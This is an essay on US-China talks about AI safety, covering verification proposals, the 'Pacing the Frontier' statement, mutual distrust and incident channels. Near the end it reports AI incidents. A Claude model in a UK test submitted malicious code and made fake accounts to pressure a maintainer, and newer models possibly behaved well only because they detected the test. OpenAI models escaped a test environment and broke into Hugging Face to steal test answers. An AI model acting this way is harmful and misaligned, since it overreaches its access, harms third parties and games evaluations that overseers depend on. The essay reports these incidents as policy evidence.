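A week before Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, welcomed talks but opposed binding agreements. It concludes from the naval and biological treaties that a country that keeps an uncheckable promise loses ground to one that breaks it. It thinks compliance seems even harder to check for AI, because the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its abilities, and permitted research looks the same as forbidden research. It suggests following the example of the Cold War hotline, with officials identifying shared concerns, setting up crisis channels and working towards a common view of AI in military systems. It also worries that the Treasury, which has no expertise in AI safety, might agree to commitments because they look like results from a summit.

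This advice treats the difficulty of verification as fixed. The schemes described earlier count chips and operations rather than parameters, and a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide, although a cluster of 1,000 is not. A hotline also does not slow a race. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing for more than twenty years. R Street's supporters could reasonably answer that governments can reconsider once somebody has shown that verification works, but somebody has to fund the trials, and R Street does not propose any.

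### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, also expects no binding agreement soon, but he wants the talks to make AI safer. He assumes that each government will take precautions when its own security requires them, whatever the other does, and he wants the talks to help both make those precautions effective. American specialists could explain how they test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators. China has spent four years building a system for registering and testing models, and Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from its methods without copying its censorship.

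Both governments have begun to act separately. In June, Washington used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks. China's Commerce Ministry has talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about controlling exports of Chinese models, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The ministry also discussed penalties for copying Chinese models, so safety was not its only aim.

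One objection is that a good test for a dangerous ability may help someone build it. Sheehan would therefore share only what helps safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. Officials could discuss more sensitive tests in general terms. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared research areas by how much each might leak or advance dangerous abilities, and found verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable for cooperation.

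A more serious problem is that the parallel approach leaves out any precaution that neither country would take alone. Suppose a precaution costs a country c and is worth a to it in reduced risk, and that the same precaution by its rival is worth b to it. Acting alone pays if a > c. If both act, each gains a + b − c, so acting together pays if

**a + b > c.**

With a = 3, b = 3 and c = 5, a country loses 2 by acting alone, but each gains 1 if both act. Testing models before release is fairly cheap, so a government may well do it alone. It has less reason to slow down alone, because a rival that keeps going would gain on it. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

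Sheehan does not ask either side to trust the other. An American official cannot simply believe a Chinese colleague who says that Beijing takes a risk very seriously, but could find out by asking detailed questions whether the Chinese side had thought about it. Sheehan is probably right about that, but understanding a risk is weak evidence of restraint. The Soviet scientists at Biopreparat understood the dangers of anthrax very well and still developed it as a weapon.

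### Verification, one claim at a time

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve researchers from China, the United States and Britain. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification would let Washington and Beijing cooperate on more risks, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

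The paper begins by turning a goal into a claim someone can check. "Humans will keep control of AI" is too vague, but "This developer ran these tests on this model before releasing it" is much better because an inspector could compare the hash of the released model with the one in the test records. The paper then discusses three ways to check a claim, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Of the methods described earlier, inspections and interviews best fit the first, cryptographic proofs the second, and chip registers and power meters the third.

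Shih and colleagues want the two countries to develop these tools in ways both can trust. They do not claim that the tools are ready, and the next steps they identify are more research, practical tests, and work with public authorities and companies to find arrangements both sides would accept.

Two of the authors had attacked Washington in June for making Anthropic cut off foreign users, and compared the order to Cold War tactics (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*). Evidently a Chinese scholar can reject American technology policy and still want to work with Americans on verification.

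Research could also substitute for a decision. In 1958 the Geneva experts agreed on a network of seismic stations that nobody built, partly because their governments had not agreed on what a ban was for. Shih and colleagues present their work as preparation for more capable systems, which may need more ambitious measures. The later history of the test ban supports starting early. American and Soviet scientists put instruments near each other's test sites in the 1980s, before their governments ratified the treaty limiting the size of tests.

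### Preparing to slow down

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026). The programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They fear that AI systems will design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The statement does not ask any company to slow down now.

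The companies want governments involved because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful competitors. Even modest cooperation between companies has been difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

American officials raise the same problem about China. "We can't pause", Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause". Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President Vance making a similar point, though he said only that he did not know whether America should pause. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing has shown no sign of wanting to slow down.

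Amodo replies in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification would let both countries slow down without trusting each other. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in making this argument. But the statement requests only the ability to slow down, and if China refused to join, the United States would have lost little more than the cost of the research. A better criticism is that the statement doesn't define "pacing", so two governments could both endorse it while imagining quite different limits.

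The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) tried to fill this gap with five tasks for the September talks. The governments have since announced one of them, an incident channel. The others were to:

- define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- set up a working group of officials, scientists and companies
- publish research on keeping AI under control
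- have the two presidents issue a joint statement on the risk of losing control

The center, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that publishing this research could benefit the United States even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers might use it to make their own models safer. Publishing it therefore requires neither verification nor a promise from Beijing.

The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use talks with China to write guidelines for periods of very rapid AI progress and to prepare for verification. But it also wants to extend the American lead, which would buy time and "increase US leverage in international negotiations", as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* puts it. Extending the lead makes sense for Washington, but it would make the offer to cooperate harder for Beijing to believe.

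### What each side says it fears

Chinese leaders have spoken more openly than Trump about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in January 2025 that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button". Chinese scientists have gone further. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Council that AI could cause human extinction, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. MIRI wants a treaty and chose quotations that support one, but the statements were public. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly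 dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

Officials in both countries also fear each other's models. Chinese officials worry that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws, against their country, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, writing from a Chinese state think tank, worries about the power that such models give to a few companies. On the American side, CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to national security. Bessent's greatest fear seems to be losing the race. *MAD problem* quotes him as saying, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over". Mythos also seems to have alarmed American officials into opening talks with China, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for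 AI Governance?*

The two governments' fears overlap most on criminals and terrorists. In August Bessent described an agenda that included keeping powerful models away from such groups. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks this is the best place to start. He suggests voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber activities that both countries consider unacceptable, and of infrastructure to protect.

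Washington and Beijing would find it much harder to agree on what governments themselves may do. Werbach (2025) points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that intelligence agencies want AI that can find unknown software flaws, and that neither country is likely to give it up. Even the phrase "loss of control" could cause trouble, because Chinese writers use it in several senses.

### Why a rival's warning counts for little

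The United States has far more computing power than China. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* compared one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site had about 7% of the capacity of the American one. If both used their chips equally well, a training run that took a month in Tennessee would take about 14 months in Inner Mongolia. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

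Two data centres can't represent whole countries, but company spending shows a similar gap. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. The two countries' models are much closer in performance. Hajdari cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March.

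Because the United States leads in chips, any form of slowdown would change its competition with China, and this makes both governments suspicious. If both countries stopped building for a year, the United States would keep its lead, so Beijing can see a joint pause as a way to hold China in second place. Washington fears that China could catch up if only the United States stopped. Washington would probably reject a low cap like MIRI's, which would cancel most of its lead.

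Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports his view and adds that some in China think American requests for safety data are a trick to obtain technical secrets. Former American officials have encouraged this fear by arguing that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

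The American companies that warn most loudly are not neutral either. In May Anthropic published a paper describing a future in which the United States keeps a 12-to-24-month lead and dominates the writing of AI rules. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, presented it as a plan to hold China back. Amodei called for tighter chip controls on 27 July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, and the pacing statement appeared with his signature the next day. He may sincerely believe that both would make the world safer, but a Chinese official could still conclude that the request for restraint was part of the same campaign. In August 玉渊谭天, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, described American "control" of AI as an attempt to make China accept rules partly written by American companies. Before any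 substantive talks, it asked for proof that those companies faced the same rules.

Washington has its own reasons to discount what China says. American diplomats complain that Beijing uses dialogue for political gain, and cite the climate talks it broke off in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July China founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 28 other countries, none of them a major Western democracy, so its calls for global safety rules can look like an attempt to write those rules itself. American officials also suspect that China will offer concessions on safety in return for chips. Sheehan would walk away if chips were all that Chinese officials wanted, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not make AI any safer.

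Probability theory shows how much a motive weakens a warning. Express a belief as odds, which are the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it is not. New evidence changes them as follows:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if not).**

Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a danger is real. This percentage and the others in the table are invented.

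| Evidence | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| American officials issue a warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| American companies halt profitable work | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Chinese scientists produce the same failure | 80% | 5% | 80% |

The warning does little to persuade Beijing because Washington might well issue it to protect its lead even if the danger were not real. Halting profitable work is more convincing because it is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after accidents in July but soon resumed most of it. Chinese researchers reproducing the failure themselves would be the best evidence in this example, since Chinese leaders would not have to rely on an American. Soviet leaders likewise heard the case against missile defence mainly from Soviet physicists.

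### Evidence that the other side could test

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's replays of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

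This is good evidence to share because it embarrasses an American company and comes from a close American ally, and neither gains much by inventing it. Chinese researchers have no lawful access to Mythos, but they could run the institute's scenario on Chinese models to see whether those attack too. However, the test does not show how the public version behaves, because the institute left internet access on and switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also more often mentioned that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they detected the test.

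Some Chinese scholars want evidence of this kind. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* calls for tests that outsiders can repeat and for records of a model's actions that nobody can secretly alter. American researchers can test many of the best Chinese models without asking permission, because anyone can download them. Chinese researchers cannot do this with the leading American models, which the companies keep on their own computers. The two sides could begin by running the same tests on one downloadable model and comparing results. If the results differed, they would know that the cause was not a hidden difference between two models.

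Meetings between scientists could help arrange such tests. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought leading Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. Their 2024 meeting in Beijing recommended red lines that AI development should not cross, and their 2025 meeting in Shanghai called for cooperation against AI systems whose goals differ from those of their makers, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have run a separate Track II dialogue since 2019. By June 2026 it had held 14 rounds, and each side had published three studies of AI terms, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). These studies may be especially useful to officials who have to define an AI incident.

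China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) finds that joint research on governance increased while official cooperation collapsed. But Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some worry that attending meetings could affect their future travel. She also points out that the people who understand frontier AI mostly work outside government. The Soviet physicists who attended Pugwash could take what they learned to their country's leadership, but it is less clear who would do that in China or the United States today.

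An accident might persuade more people than any meeting. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had long favoured rapid development, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks that honestly showing China what happened would influence it greatly. The Center for American Progress suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing at which Chinese officials could ask questions. Those officials may already be interested in the case, since Xiao writes that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain the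 break-in.

But a worse accident could look like an attack. If an American model disabled a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether anyone had ordered it, and they would be least likely to trust American assurances at that moment. Xiao therefore wants each government to name emergency contacts before a crisis. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adding consultations and a review after each incident. The reviewers would need enough of the model's records to establish what had happened, but the company that owned the model would probably be reluctant to hand them over.
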